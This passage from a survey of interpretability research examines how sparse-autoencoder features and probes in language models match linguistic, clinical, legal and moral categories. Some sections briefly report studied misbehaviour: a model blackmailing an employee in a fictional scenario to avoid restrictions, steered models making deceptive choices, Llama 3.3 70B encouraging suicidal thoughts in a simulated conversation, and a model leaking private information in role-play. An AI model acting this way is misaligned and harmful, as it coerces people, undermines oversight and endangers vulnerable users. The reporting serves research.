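Features for particular words and word pieces were important early in training, and broader grammatical features became important later. New features kept appearing after accuracy had levelled off, so the model was still changing how it did the task. OLMo-1B developed similarly over 3 trillion tokens.

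Not all the later features correspond to textbook categories. Prepositions do, but "plural nouns for people" combines grammatical number with a type of meaning, and another feature responded to compound nouns, particularly in scientific writing. A study that started from part-of-speech labels would have only partly identified the last two.

In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, some early features worked only in English, and later ones often covered several languages. One responded to relative pronouns in Arabic, English, French, Portuguese and Spanish. But Hindi shared few of its most important features with the other languages, and most of the shared ones were for punctuation and brackets.

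The descriptions are the weakest part of this evidence. Bayazit and colleagues wrote them by hand from the texts on which each feature was strongest, and they could not interpret some of the early features. They also used gradients to estimate the effect of removing each feature, rather than removing every feature in turn.

### Do SAEs favour shallow features?

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that standard SAEs are biased towards shallow features, such as one for "The" at the start of a sentence. If so, a search that relies on SAEs will underestimate how much linguistic structure a model represents. They attribute the bias to training that treats each token independently of its neighbours. Topic and meaning usually persist for many tokens, while grammatical details change from word to word, but the training doesn't reward an SAE for capturing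 this difference. *Priors in time* similarly argues that standard SAEs assume concepts occur independently from one token to the next.

The objection is mainly about meaning and context. Bhalla and colleagues find that standard SAEs represent parts of speech well, so the objection does little to undermine results on syntax. But it matters for the semantic and pragmatic features in LinguaLens. LinguaLens's edits remove the words that signal a phenomenon, so a feature that responded only to the word "please" could get a high match score for politeness.

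We should also expect SAEs to focus somewhat on individual words, because word identity accounts for a large share of the variance and representing it reduces the squared error that SAEs are trained to minimise. The objection's new point is that SAEs may poorly represent the even larger share due to context.

The proposed fix divides the SAE's features into a high-level group (20%) and a low-level group (80%) and changes the quantity that training minimises:

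$$\|h - \hat{h}_{\text{high}}\|^2 + \|h - \hat{h}_{\text{all}}\|^2 + \alpha \times \text{contrast}$$

The first term trains the high-level features to reconstruct the activation on their own, and the second trains all the features to reconstruct it together. The contrast term is small when the high-level features have similar strengths on neighbouring tokens and different strengths on tokens from other texts. The comparison with other texts prevents the SAE from keeping these features constant everywhere.

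Bhalla and colleagues tested this on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B using exam questions. Probes on the new SAEs were much better than probes on standard ones at identifying a question's subject, such as European history, and which question a token came from. The two were about equally good at identifying parts of speech. Steering with the high-level features also changed the meaning of the output with less damage to its coherence. Since the SAEs were trained without the subject labels, the results are reasonable evidence that standard SAEs miss something the model represents, although the subject of an exam question is a crude measure of meaning.

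The new SAE for Gemma explained 75% of the variance, and the two standard designs explained 75% and 76%, so comparing overall variance explained would not have revealed the difference in what the features represent.

The design also involves a trade-off. When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour, accuracy at telling which question a token came from rose by 11 percentage points, but accuracy for parts of speech fell by 10. Some meaningful features may also not be smooth. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that features for concepts commonly respond at scattered positions in a text. The contrast term would discourage such features from joining the high-level group, even though they represent the kind of meaning that group is supposed to capture.

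## Clinical psychology: symptoms and diagnostic categories

Most sentences express no symptom of a mental disorder, so clinical labels will explain little of a model's activations on ordinary text. Researchers have mostly asked other questions, such as whether a model represents each symptom differently and how its behaviour changes when they steer it towards one.

### Rival schemes

DSM-5 requires at least five of nine symptoms for a major depressive episode, including low mood or anhedonia. Patients with very different symptoms can meet this definition. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues cite a count from STAR*D, a large American study of depression treatment, in which 3,703 patients with the same diagnosis had 1,030 different combinations of symptoms.

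Dimensional systems such as HiTOP (the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology) replace diagnoses with graded scores. They group symptoms that tend to occur together into narrow dimensions, and those dimensions into broader ones. Depression and most anxiety disorders, for example, share a broad "internalising" dimension.

In psychologist Denny Borsboom's network theory, a disorder is a set of symptoms that cause one another. Guilt may lead to low mood, low mood to hopelessness, and hopelessness to more guilt, so the loop can continue after its original cause is gone.

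For an encoding probe, DSM-5 provides nine yes/no labels and HiTOP provides a set of graded ones. The network theory adds claims about which symptom leads to which, but a regression of activations on labels can't test them. The studies below mostly use DSM-5 symptoms or similar lists. One tests the network theory, and none uses HiTOP.

### Symptom vectors for depression

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues built their vectors from 51 short symptom descriptions. These came from DSM-5, the World Health Organization's ICD-10, two rating scales for clinicians (HAM-D and MADRS), a patient questionnaire (PHQ-9) and PROCEED, a list of outcomes that matter to patients. One psychiatrist sorted the descriptions into groups, a second checked them, and the two discussed disagreements until they agreed.

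With 51 descriptions, nine symptoms would have had fewer than six each on average. The researchers therefore merged them into three groups to gain statistical power:

- **Mood** (19 descriptions): low mood, anhedonia, guilt and poor concentration
- **Somatic** (24): changes in appetite, sleep or movement, and fatigue
- **Suicidality** (8)

In a pilot, the PROCEED descriptions stood apart from all the others because they were written as bullet points. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4 rewrite every text as plain prose about a third person. They then ran the rewritten descriptions through Gemma-3-27B-PT and averaged each description's activations over its tokens. They chose layer 21, where the groups were furthest apart relative to the spread within them. Each symptom vector is one group's average activation at that layer.

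The three vectors are almost parallel, because each contains everything the descriptions have in common, such as being English prose about a patient. Projecting a passage onto them one at a time would give three nearly redundant scores. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues instead look for the mixture of the three that comes closest to the passage's average activation $c$:

$$c \approx \beta_1 v_{\text{mood}} + \beta_2 v_{\text{somatic}} + \beta_3 v_{\text{suicidality}}$$

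This amounts to a least-squares regression, so each coefficient measures what one vector adds to the other two. But when vectors are this similar, small differences between passages can cause large changes in the coefficients.

The test used 423 other passages from a memoir of depression, a clinical handbook and the Reddit posts in ReDSM5. These are the median coefficients:

| Clinicians' label | Mood | Somatic | Suicidality |
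|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | −0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Somatic | −0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Suicidality | −0.74 | 0.34 | 1.40 |

In each column, the group of passages with the matching label scores highest, which is the agreement with clinicians that the researchers report. But in each row, the highest score is for suicidality, even for passages about sleep or appetite. Anyone who labelled passages by their highest coefficient would probably label most of them as suicidality.

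Each row also adds up to about 1, as expected if the coefficients must together reproduce the large part that the three vectors share. A passage's mood score can then fall only because its suicidality score rises, so the coefficients don't measure how much of each symptom is present.

Another problem is that the difference in the mood column could partly be a difference between books and forum posts. All 141 mood passages came from the two books, whereas 88 of the 141 somatic passages and 106 of the 141 suicidality passages came from Reddit. The somatic column is more convincing, because the somatic and suicidality passages have a fairly similar mix of sources but quite different scores (0.74 and 0.34).

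Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues also made a single depression vector by subtracting the average activation of nine cheerful texts from the average of the three symptom vectors. It separated the 423 passages from 423 descriptions of happy moments with an AUC of 0.79. The happy moment with the highest depression score was "Their sore throat cleared up". The researchers consider the score usable for comparing groups of texts but not for classifying individual texts. They have not tested any of their measures against diagnoses or treatment outcomes.

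### Symptom profiles and the geometry of embeddings

Zhu, Duan and Li's comparison of 28 Reddit communities uses a finer scheme of 14 symptom dimensions. The scheme includes most of the DSM-5 symptoms of depression and adds others, such as worry, social withdrawal, health anxiety and trauma-related avoidance. Some of the additions follow the Research Domain Criteria, an American research framework that spans multiple diagnoses.

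Zhu, Duan and Li compare two communities' symptom profiles using the *Jaccard distance*, which is 1 minus the fraction of their combined symptoms that both communities have. The depression forum has nine symptoms and the suicide-watch forum has eight. They share seven and have ten between them, so their distance is 1 − 7/10 = 0.3. The autism forum has only social withdrawal, which the depression forum also has, so the distance between those two is 1 − 1/9 ≈ 0.89.

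They then measure the distances between the communities' average embeddings and correlate the rank order of the two sets of distances. For the 17 mental-health communities, the correlations were:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.63 | 0.76 |

The fine-tuning trained the models to recognise which community a post came from, without using the symptom profiles. This improved the match, but communities with similar symptoms may also discuss similar subjects. The addiction and alcoholism forums, for example, have identical profiles and presumably share much of their vocabulary.

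Zhu, Duan and Li tested four such alternatives. Before fine-tuning, the smaller model's correlation across all 28 communities was 0.70. It fell to 0.68 after controlling for emotional tone, 0.64 for writing style, 0.57 for emotional and social word categories, and 0.42 for topics. The original correlation partly reflects the split between mental-health forums and the rest, so these controls don't show how much of the match among the 17 mental-health forums would remain. The confidence intervals come from resampling posts rather than communities, so they understate the uncertainty about whether the result would hold for other forums.

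A match of this kind does not measure how much of the variance in the embeddings comes from differences between communities. Rank correlation compares only the order of the distances, so it would be the same whether that share were 50% or 0.5%.

### An SAE trained with symptom labels

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, tested the network theory on twelve models. They chose six symptoms of depression and paired each with an opposite from mania:

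| Depression | Mania |
|---|---|
| depressed mood | manic mood |
| low self-esteem | grandiosity |
| negativity bias | positivity bias |
| guilt | lack of remorse |
| risk aversion | risk seeking |
| self-harm | hostility |

They left out symptoms that don't apply to a language model, such as poor sleep, and symptoms that would be normal in one, such as apathy.

An ordinary SAE might not learn a feature for any of these, so Lee and colleagues added the labels to its training. Their SAE takes the average activation of a sentence and minimises

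$$\text{reconstruction error} + \text{classification error} + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

The classification term ties the first twelve features to the twelve symptoms, while the others can represent anything. In Qwen3-32B, these twelve features classified sentences with F1 scores of 0.83 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect. But the sentences were probably easy to classify, because language models wrote them and the researchers kept only those in which two other labelling runs also detected the intended symptom.

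To test whether one symptom would lead to others, the researchers asked a model the same 30 questions about itself in each of 50 rounds. For each question, the model saw its previous answers to the other 29. During the first 25 rounds, they steered its answers to four questions towards one symptom. Features for related symptoms also became active. Depressive symptoms mainly activated one another, as did manic symptoms. Many of these features stayed active after the steering stopped.

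Lee and colleagues interpret this as a self-sustaining network of symptoms. A simpler possible explanation is that the model just continued in the gloomy tone of its earlier answers. The steering directly affected only four answers, so it could influence the other 26 only through the text of earlier ones. The instructions also described the model as "capable of subjective experience", which encourages it to play such a character.

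The best evidence against this explanation comes from a test in which the researchers activated either one symptom or several, then told the model to answer normally. In larger models, the instruction worked less well when several symptoms were active, even after controlling for the strength of the activations. Lee and colleagues argue that if the model were only keeping its answers coherent, the instruction would work less well with a single symptom active. But several related symptoms arguably make a more coherent character than one, so the result fits both explanations.

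Steering changed behaviour beyond the symptom itself. In simulated social situations and games, more negativity bias led to fewer helpful decisions and more aggressive, deceptive and avoidant ones. The features are therefore useful for influencing the model, whether or not the network theory explains them correctly.

### Describing the text and describing the model

A clinical label can describe a text or the model that processes it. When a passage gets a high suicidality score in Gemma, the score describes the passage and is not evidence that the model is in a suicidal state. The same applies to the profiles of Reddit communities and to the labels that *Beyond Accuracy* (Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman, 2026) uses to study a classifier of suicidal posts. Those labels, such as "financial crisis" and "bullying", name what a post is about.

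Labels for the model itself describe its tone, its choices or the character it plays. Lee and colleagues start with labels for text, which mark the symptoms a sentence's speaker expresses. Sentences that only analyse or deny a symptom count as negative examples. The researchers then apply the features to a chatbot's answers about itself, where the speaker is the chatbot's own character. This can show what the answers express, but more evidence is needed to show that a lasting state lies behind them.

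### Emotion directions

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such a state in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text.

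The resulting vectors mostly respond to the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming words. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. The "terrified" vector was stronger in later layers when the dose was a dangerous 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg. The user expresses no fear in either case, so the vector did not simply reflect the user's stated emotion.

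A high score also doesn't show whose emotion it is. Sofroniew and colleagues extracted vectors from dialogues and found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another, nearly perpendicular set for the other party's. The same two sets applied to the user, the assistant and characters called Person 1 and Person 2. An overseer who saw a strong "sad" signal would have to check whose turn it was before attributing the sadness to the assistant's character.

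The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state by training a classifier on dialogues in which some characters hid their emotion or talked about something unrelated. It picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But the natural documents it scored highest had passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training data. The researchers found no good evidence of a persistent state for the assistant. They note that one could exist in a non-linear form, or that the model could instead retrieve the emotion from earlier tokens through attention when needed.

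The vectors affect behaviour even without a persistent state. Sofroniew and colleagues placed an earlier version of the model in a fictional scenario where it could blackmail an employee to avoid restrictions. Steering towards "desperate" made blackmail more frequent, and steering towards "calm" made it less frequent. The researchers call such patterns functional emotions and stress that these don't imply the model feels anything.

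The vectors for the 171 words partly recover an expert scheme, though the word list itself is not one. Their two main directions of variation correlate at 0.81 and 0.66 with human ratings of pleasantness and energy, the two scales in Russell's model. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports similar correlations for pleasantness in two open models, 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B and 0.76 in Apertus-8B. For energy, the correlations in both models were more than twice as high with stories written by Gemma as with stories written by Apertus.

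### Persona directions

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues linked character traits to directions in a model's activations. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues extended this to whole characters in *The Assistant Axis* (2026). They had three models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role, they averaged the activations of the responses that fitted it to get a role vector. The main direction of variation among the role vectors runs from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the models' default assistant character lies near the reviewer and consultant end. The *assistant axis* is the average activation for this default character minus the average of the role vectors.

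A model's position on the axis labels the character it is playing. Steering away from the assistant end made models more likely to adopt another identity, sometimes with an invented human life. Steering towards the assistant end reduced harmful replies to prompts that ask a model to play a harmful character. Preventing activations from falling below a set point on the axis cut such replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

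The axis also matters for clinical uses of chatbots. In simulated conversations, models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code but drifted away from it when the exchange resembled therapy. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

Even this label for the model depends heavily on the text. Lu and colleagues predicted 53–77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis from the user's latest message alone. A shift may therefore reflect a change of subject more than a lasting change in the model.

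### How much of the activations do these schemes explain?

Several of these studies report percentages of variance, but not of the same thing:

| Study | Figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | 26% and 15% for the top two components | differences among 171 emotion vectors |
| Lu and colleagues | 70% for the top 4, 8 or 19 components, depending on the model | differences among 377–463 role vectors |
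| Lu and colleagues | 19.4–33.6% for the components of persona space | all activation variance on 18,777 chat responses |

The figures in the first two rows describe averages over many responses or stories, and averaging has already removed most of the variation. Only the last row describes the activations themselves. Its figure should be judged by the number of components it includes, since 20–30% would be a lot for four components and much less for four hundred. Yes/no labels for the same personas would also explain less. Lu and colleagues think the rest of the variance probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses.

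None of the studies described here reports a share of activation variance for a clinical scheme. A rough one can be calculated for the three symptom groups in Gemma, because Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues report a statistic $F$ that compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. For $g$ groups and $n$ texts,

$$\text{share explained} = \frac{F(g-1)}{F(g-1) + (n-g)} = \frac{6.91 \times 2}{6.91 \times 2 + 48} \approx 22\%$$

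Random labels would explain about 4% of the variance across 51 texts on average, so the groups, which explain 22%, do capture something. But the 22% was measured under favorable conditions. The researchers chose the layer using the same texts, and the figure applies to averages over whole descriptions. Every text also describes a symptom of depression, which removes nearly all the variation in subject that ordinary text would have.

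Suppose instead that 1% of the passages in a general collection described such symptoms, and that these passages varied no more than the rest. Distinguishing the three groups would then explain at most 1% of 22%, or about 0.2% of the variance. Separating symptom passages from the rest would explain some additional variance, but that requires only one label, not a clinical scheme.

A longer list would help somewhat, but because of the limit on additive labels, even the 14 symptom dimensions can explain no more of the content variance than the top 14 principal components do. In the models that Delisle and Tan measured, those components explain less than half of it.

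## Legal doctrine: the factors of trade-secret law

Lawyers in common-law countries argue from precedent by comparing the facts of a new dispute with those of decided cases. Each side argues that the similarities or differences favour it. Since the 1980s, researchers in AI and law have catalogued the facts that matter in these comparisons. Their best-known catalogue covers American trade-secret disputes, in which a plaintiff accuses a defendant of wrongly taking its confidential information.

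### From HYPO to CATO

HYPO, a program by Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley, represented these facts as *dimensions*, scales that run from favouring one side to favouring the other, such as the number of outsiders the plaintiff told about the secret. CATO, which Vincent Aleven built in the 1990s to teach students to argue from cases, instead used 26 yes/no factors, 13 favouring the plaintiff and 13 the defendant.

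The two reverse-engineering factors, F16 (the secret could be reverse-engineered) and F25 (the defendant did reverse-engineer it), help the defendant for different reasons. F16 concerns how easily the secret can be learned from the product, while F25 concerns how the defendant learned it. If a defendant bribed an employee for drawings of an easily copied product, F16 applies but F25 does not. Courts can treat this difference as decisive. In the Goldberg case, the judges held that Medtronic could not escape its duty of confidence by pointing to lawful means of learning the secret that it had not used.

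Yes/no factors lose some of what the scales expressed. *ANGELIC Secrets* (Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon) puts the 26 factors back on seven scales and uses them to predict the outcomes of 32 real cases. The program got 29 right, compared with 25 for an earlier version with yes/no factors. The paper attributes the gain to better handling of F16, which had carried too much weight as a yes/no factor. A gain on only 32 cases is modest evidence, but it suggests that a yes/no label for F16 omits legally relevant information. If a language model represents how easy a product is to copy, part of that representation will end up in the remainder.

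### A corpus with one factor at a time

Zhang and Ashley tested whether three open models represent all 26 factors. Because real cases usually contain several factors, the researchers had a language model, Tencent's Hy3, write passages of two to four sentences that each express one factor. The passages vary in industry, type of information and narrative style. A second model labelled each passage against all 26 definitions, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers kept a passage only if the labels confirmed its intended factor and any other factor followed logically from that one. This left 6,992 passages with a factor, or 217 to 324 per factor, and 901 with none.

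Human labels, assigned without seeing the models' labels, matched them on 217 of 220 passages (98.6%). This is good evidence that the labels are accurate across the corpus as a whole, but not for each factor, because the sample had only eight passages per factor. Even if all eight were labeled correctly, the error rate for that factor could still be about 30%. The filtering had also removed the passages whose labels contradicted the intended factor, and these were probably the hard ones.

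Zhang and Ashley tested Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B. At three layers, about a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each model, they averaged each passage's activations over all its tokens except the first. They trained a probe for each factor to separate passages about that factor from factor-free passages and from passages about other factors. At the best of the three layers, every factor's probe in every model had an AUC between 0.998 and 1.000 on held-out passages.

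They also tried classifiers that used only one or five SAE features. These are the mean AUCs over the 26 factors at the middle layer:

| SAE features used | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five chosen at random | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.578 |
| The best one | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| The best five | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.986 |

The researchers chose the features on the training passages and scored them on other passages, so the matches are not due to chance. When they resampled the training passages for Qwen3-8B, they got largely the same five features for 22 of the 26 factors.

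The exact locations are less informative. Zhang and Ashley list the layer and feature with the highest single-feature AUC for each factor in each model, 78 locations in all. But the best layer's AUC was typically only 0.011 higher than the next best layer's, so a factor's listed layer is rarely the only good place to find it.

The hardest factor for a single feature to detect was F14, the defendant's use of materials under confidentiality restrictions, with AUCs of 0.861, 0.911 and 0.893. Using five features raised the AUCs to about 0.97. F14 may need several features because it combines two ideas. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues place it on both their scale for agreements and their scale for dubious methods. But they also link F15, that the plaintiff was the only manufacturer, to two legal values, and it counts against this explanation because a single feature reaches an AUC of 0.99 for it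 in both Qwen models.

### Wording alone does as well

Zhang and Ashley also trained a classifier on TF-IDF scores, which count the words and word pairs in a passage and give more weight to rarer ones. This classifier's AUC was also near-perfect, though it used no language model and had no information about word order beyond adjacent pairs.

Three of the four published passages for F19 (the plaintiff took no security measures) contain the words "on a shared drive with no access controls", although they describe different companies and industries. The training and test passages came from the same procedure, so a classifier can learn such phrases from one set and find them in the other. Some positive and negative passages differ in length, which a classifier could also use.

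The probes therefore show that the activations contain enough information to identify the factor, but that information may be only which words occurred. An untrained model might also do well on this test, since averaging its activations over a passage gives something close to a word count. Conditional probing, which gives the classifier both the words and the activations, would not help here. The words alone already score almost 1, so adding the activations could barely raise the score.

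The TF-IDF result is harder to compare with the single SAE features because the TF-IDF classifier can use its whole vocabulary. A fairer baseline would be the best single word or phrase for one feature, and the best five words or phrases for five features.

### Passages that would separate the explanations

To separate wording from legal facts, researchers need passages that change one while keeping the other. Here are some invented examples for F16 and F25:

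| Passage | F16: could be | F25: was |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant took the pump apart and measured the valve. | yes | yes |
| Anyone could take the pump apart and measure the valve, but the defendant bribed an employee for the drawings. | yes | no |
| The defendant took the pump apart, but the valve crumbled before anyone could measure it, as it always does. | no | no |
| Its engineers bought one in a shop and worked out the design from the pieces. | yes | yes |

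The first three passages share most of their key words but differ in their legal facts. The fourth describes the same facts as the first in different words. If a classifier trained on the original corpus tracks the factors, its scores should follow the last two columns. If it tracks words about disassembly, it should score the first three alike and may miss the fourth. The researchers should not retrain it on the new passages before testing it, because it could then learn new cues, such as the word "but". Zhang and Ashley propose similar tests, such as using passages in which someone other than the plaintiff took the security measures. They also want to try their classifiers on full judicial opinions.

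An, Huang and colleagues (2022) ran a test of this kind in *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?*, using five models that predict the charge from the facts of a Chinese criminal case. Chinese judges mostly use a theory in which every crime has four elements: the offender, the interest harmed, the conduct and the mental state. Probes identified fairly well which elements a sentence described, with F1 scores of 0.51 to 0.85, compared with 0.19 to 0.27 for random labels. Probes on language models never trained to predict charges generally did slightly better, because the ordinary meaning of the words is often enough to recognise an element.

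Snatching property counts as forcible seizure, but it becomes robbery if the offender is armed. An and colleagues then added a knife to 200 descriptions of forcible seizure, and a BERT-based model stopped predicting forcible seizure in 85.5% of cases. When they added a baton, it did so in only 12%. The model had apparently learned to associate robbery with knives rather than with weapons in general. These models are small and old, and a current one would very likely treat a baton as a weapon. But the probes did not reveal the problem, which appeared only when the researchers replaced a common wording with a rare one.

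### When two factors share a feature

In some cases, the same SAE feature was the best match for two factors:

| Model | Factors | Layer and feature |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | F16 (could be reverse-engineered) and F25 (was reverse-engineered) | 7 / 20148 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | F20 (known to competitors) and F24 (available from public sources) | 7 / 14203 |
| Qwen3-8B | F24 and F27 (disclosed by the plaintiff in a public forum) | 18 / 39452 |
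| Gemma-2 2B | F24 and F27 | 13 / 15378 |

Both factors in every shared pair concern the same subject. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues link eight of the 26 factors to the question of whether the defendant could get, or did get, the information by legitimate means. Every shared pair consists of two of these eight factors, which form only 28 of the 325 possible pairs.

The factors in each pair are still legally distinct. If a rival publishes the plaintiff's formula, F24 applies but F27 does not. If the plaintiff presents the formula at a conference, F27 applies, and the defendant can also argue that the plaintiff failed to protect its secret. Anyone who used Qwen3-8B's feature 39452 to detect F27 would probably also flag cases in which the plaintiff had disclosed nothing.

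A feature can have a high AUC for F25 even if it cannot distinguish F25 from F16. The test set has about 135 passages per factor, so F16 passages make up only about 3.5% of the negatives for F25. A feature that separated F25 perfectly from everything except F16 would still score about 0.98. The feature the two factors share in Qwen3-1.7B scores 0.951 for F25, which doesn't show whether it can tell them apart. The F16 score is even less informative on this point, because F16's negatives exclude every passage whose factor implies F16. That includes the F25 passages, since actual reverse engineering implies that reverse engineering was possible.

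The full activations do separate F25 from F16. Even with so few F16 passages among the negatives, an AUC of 0.998 or more means that the F25 probe must rank F25 passages above F16 passages roughly nine times out of ten or more. So a shared feature does not show that the model confuses the factors. The feature may represent what they have in common, such as taking a product apart, while other features represent the difference. A different SAE might also have a separate feature for each factor. However, the difference the probe detects may be one of wording, since wording alone can identify every factor in this corpus.

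### The missing share of variance

None of these AUCs measures how much of the variance in the activations a factor explains. Together, the 26 factors cannot explain more variance than the top 26 principal components. That limit is probably higher for Zhang and Ashley's data than for ordinary text, because the passages are all short business disputes and the activations are averages over tokens.

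A researcher could compute the missing figure from their corpus by predicting the averaged activations from 26 factor columns and columns for industry, type of information, narrative style and word counts, then leaving out the factors to see how much they add. The result would apply to a corpus in which almost nine in ten passages express a factor. On ordinary text the figure would be close to zero, because trade-secret disputes are rare.

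### Other legal concepts inside models

Evidence about other legal concepts is thin, and little of it tests whether a model represents a particular doctrine. The closest work on rights and duties, *Impacts of Continued Legal Pre-Training and IFT on LLMs' Latent Representations* (Ho, 2024), compared Mistral 7B with two versions trained further on legal text. Ho measured how much attention each model paid to the words expressing seven concepts, including a permission, a prohibition and a condition. For four of the seven, legal training changed the average attention by hardly more than 0.01. But Ho used only one text per concept, and a model can represent a concept without paying extra attention to the words that express it.

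Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, studied privacy norms, which overlap with privacy law. In the theory they use, whether sharing information is appropriate depends on three elements: what the information is, who receives it and the terms on which it was shared. They varied one element at a time through five values. In all four models they tested, the directions that best separated one element's values identified those values almost perfectly, but identified the other two elements' values no better than chance (20%). This design isolates each element well, although the five values also differ in wording. On a separate benchmark of privacy scenarios, a probe trained on the researchers' own examples reached an AUC of at most 0.84. The trade-secret probes could show a similar drop in performance on real court opinions.

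Llama-3.1-8B did not always follow the norms that could be decoded from its representations. It disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 role-play scenarios. Steering along all three elements together cut this rate to 5%, but steering along a single element increased it.

Models can also struggle to reason with factors they are given. In CATO, factors support broader concerns, which in turn support the issues that decide a case. A lawyer can play down a missing factor if another one supports the same concern. Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, gave six models this hierarchy and pairs of cases coded as factors. The models were good at listing the differences, but they found exactly the right set of *significant* differences only 11% to 34% of the time. Newer models may do much better. The hierarchy is also part of the doctrine, and a separate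 probe for each factor cannot test whether a model represents that hierarchy.

*Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (Onami, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study, covering seven models and legal questions from China, the United States and Switzerland. Switching off the 0.5% of neurons that mattered most for a task usually reduced accuracy to almost zero, while switching off the same number of random neurons reduced it far less. The neurons for the three legal tasks overlapped more than most, which Onami and colleagues take as a sign of legal components that span jurisdictions.

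But scores near zero are far below chance on multiple-choice questions, so the models had probably stopped giving usable answers. In four of the models, the legal neurons also overlapped substantially with those for medical and common-sense questions. The neurons may therefore have more to do with reading long questions and choosing an option than with any legal concept.

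## Moral psychology: moral foundations

CATO's factors come from decided cases, so lawyers can check them against what the courts wrote. Moral psychologists have no such record, and they disagree about how many kinds of moral concern people have. Some researchers now look for evidence on that question inside language models.

### Three theories and their predictions

Jonathan Haidt, Craig Joseph and Jesse Graham, who developed moral foundations theory, hold that each of its five foundations evolved in response to a different problem. A later version adds liberty. Of the original five, care and fairness are called *individualizing* because they protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity are called *binding* because they hold groups together.

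Oliver Scott Curry's theory of morality as cooperation starts from game theory. *Less Is Moral* (2026) lists the theory's seven domains as family values, group loyalty, reciprocity, heroism, deference, fairness and property rights. Group loyalty corresponds to the loyalty foundation and deference to the authority foundation, but family values, heroism and property rights have no corresponding foundation.

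Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue that perceived harm underlies all moral judgment. In their view, people condemn the desecration of a grave because they sense that it harms someone, such as the dead person's family.

These are theories about people. To get predictions about a language model, we have to assume that a model trained on human text represents moral concerns roughly as people do:

| Theory | Moral directions in the model | Arrangement |
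|---|---|---|
| Moral foundations | five, or six with liberty | care close to fairness; loyalty, authority and sanctity close together |
| Morality as cooperation | seven | separate directions for family, heroism and property |
| Perceived harm | one that matters for judgment | acts lie further along it the more harmful they seem, whatever the concern |

### Directions from moral vignettes

Yu and colleagues built their foundation directions from about 200 one-sentence scenarios per foundation. In one scenario for care, a girl laughs at another student for forgetting her lines in a school play. Psychologists had published some of the scenarios, GPT-5-mini wrote the rest, and human experts checked them. In the contrast scenarios, someone breaks a social convention but does nothing immoral. Without this control, the directions might represent only that someone broke a rule.

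The researchers tested the directions on Reddit posts that human annotators had labelled with a single foundation. They used seven base models and the instruction-tuned version of each, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. At the best layer of each base model, posts about a foundation scored 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations higher on its direction than control posts. The median difference was largest for authority (0.39) and smallest for loyalty (0.24). These medians correspond to AUCs of about 0.61 and 0.56.

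The directions carry over from short scenarios to real posts, and base models already have them. But the separation is weak, and choosing the best layer makes it look somewhat stronger than it is. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the moral posts scored lower than the control posts at a third of the layers, averaged over the foundations. Instruction tuning reduced that share to 4%. It strengthened the care direction in that model but weakened all five directions in Qwen2.5-7B.

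Yu and colleagues also steered the models while they answered a moral questionnaire with five-point ratings. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the foundation rose and fell almost linearly with the size of the push. The researchers searched every layer for such a response, which made them more likely to find one. The effects varied in size. For Llama-3.1-8B, the reported slopes imply that a push a fifth as long as a typical activation moves the rating by about 0.3 points in the instruction-tuned version and by less than 0.1 in the base version.

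These results show that later layers respond to the directions, but not that the foundations are separate. The count of 68 is based only on the score for the foundation being steered, so it would be the same if steering towards care raised the fairness and sanctity scores just as much.

Applying a direction from authority to care also changed the models' answers to a questionnaire about general values. The answers changed as moral psychologists would predict in 64 of 84 cases. But the models' descriptions of their own politics changed as predicted in only 4 of the 14.

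### Angles between six probes

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured the angles between foundations, mainly in OLMo-2 1B, which has 16 layers. For each of the six foundations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 40 pairs of sentences, each with a moral sentence and a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. At every layer, a probe for each foundation learned to tell the moral sentences from the neutral ones.

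All six probes reached 100% accuracy at their best layer, though on only 16 test sentences each. A single detector for moral content could have done equally well, because the task didn't require distinguishing one foundation from another. The evidence for separate foundations therefore has to come from the angles.

The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. At a middle layer, the average over the 15 pairs of foundations was 0.26. The lowest value was 0.19, for care and authority, and the highest was 0.33, for loyalty and authority. To see what 0.26 means, suppose each direction $v_i$ combines one shared direction $u$ with a part $e_i$ of its own, all at right angles to one another and scaled to length one:

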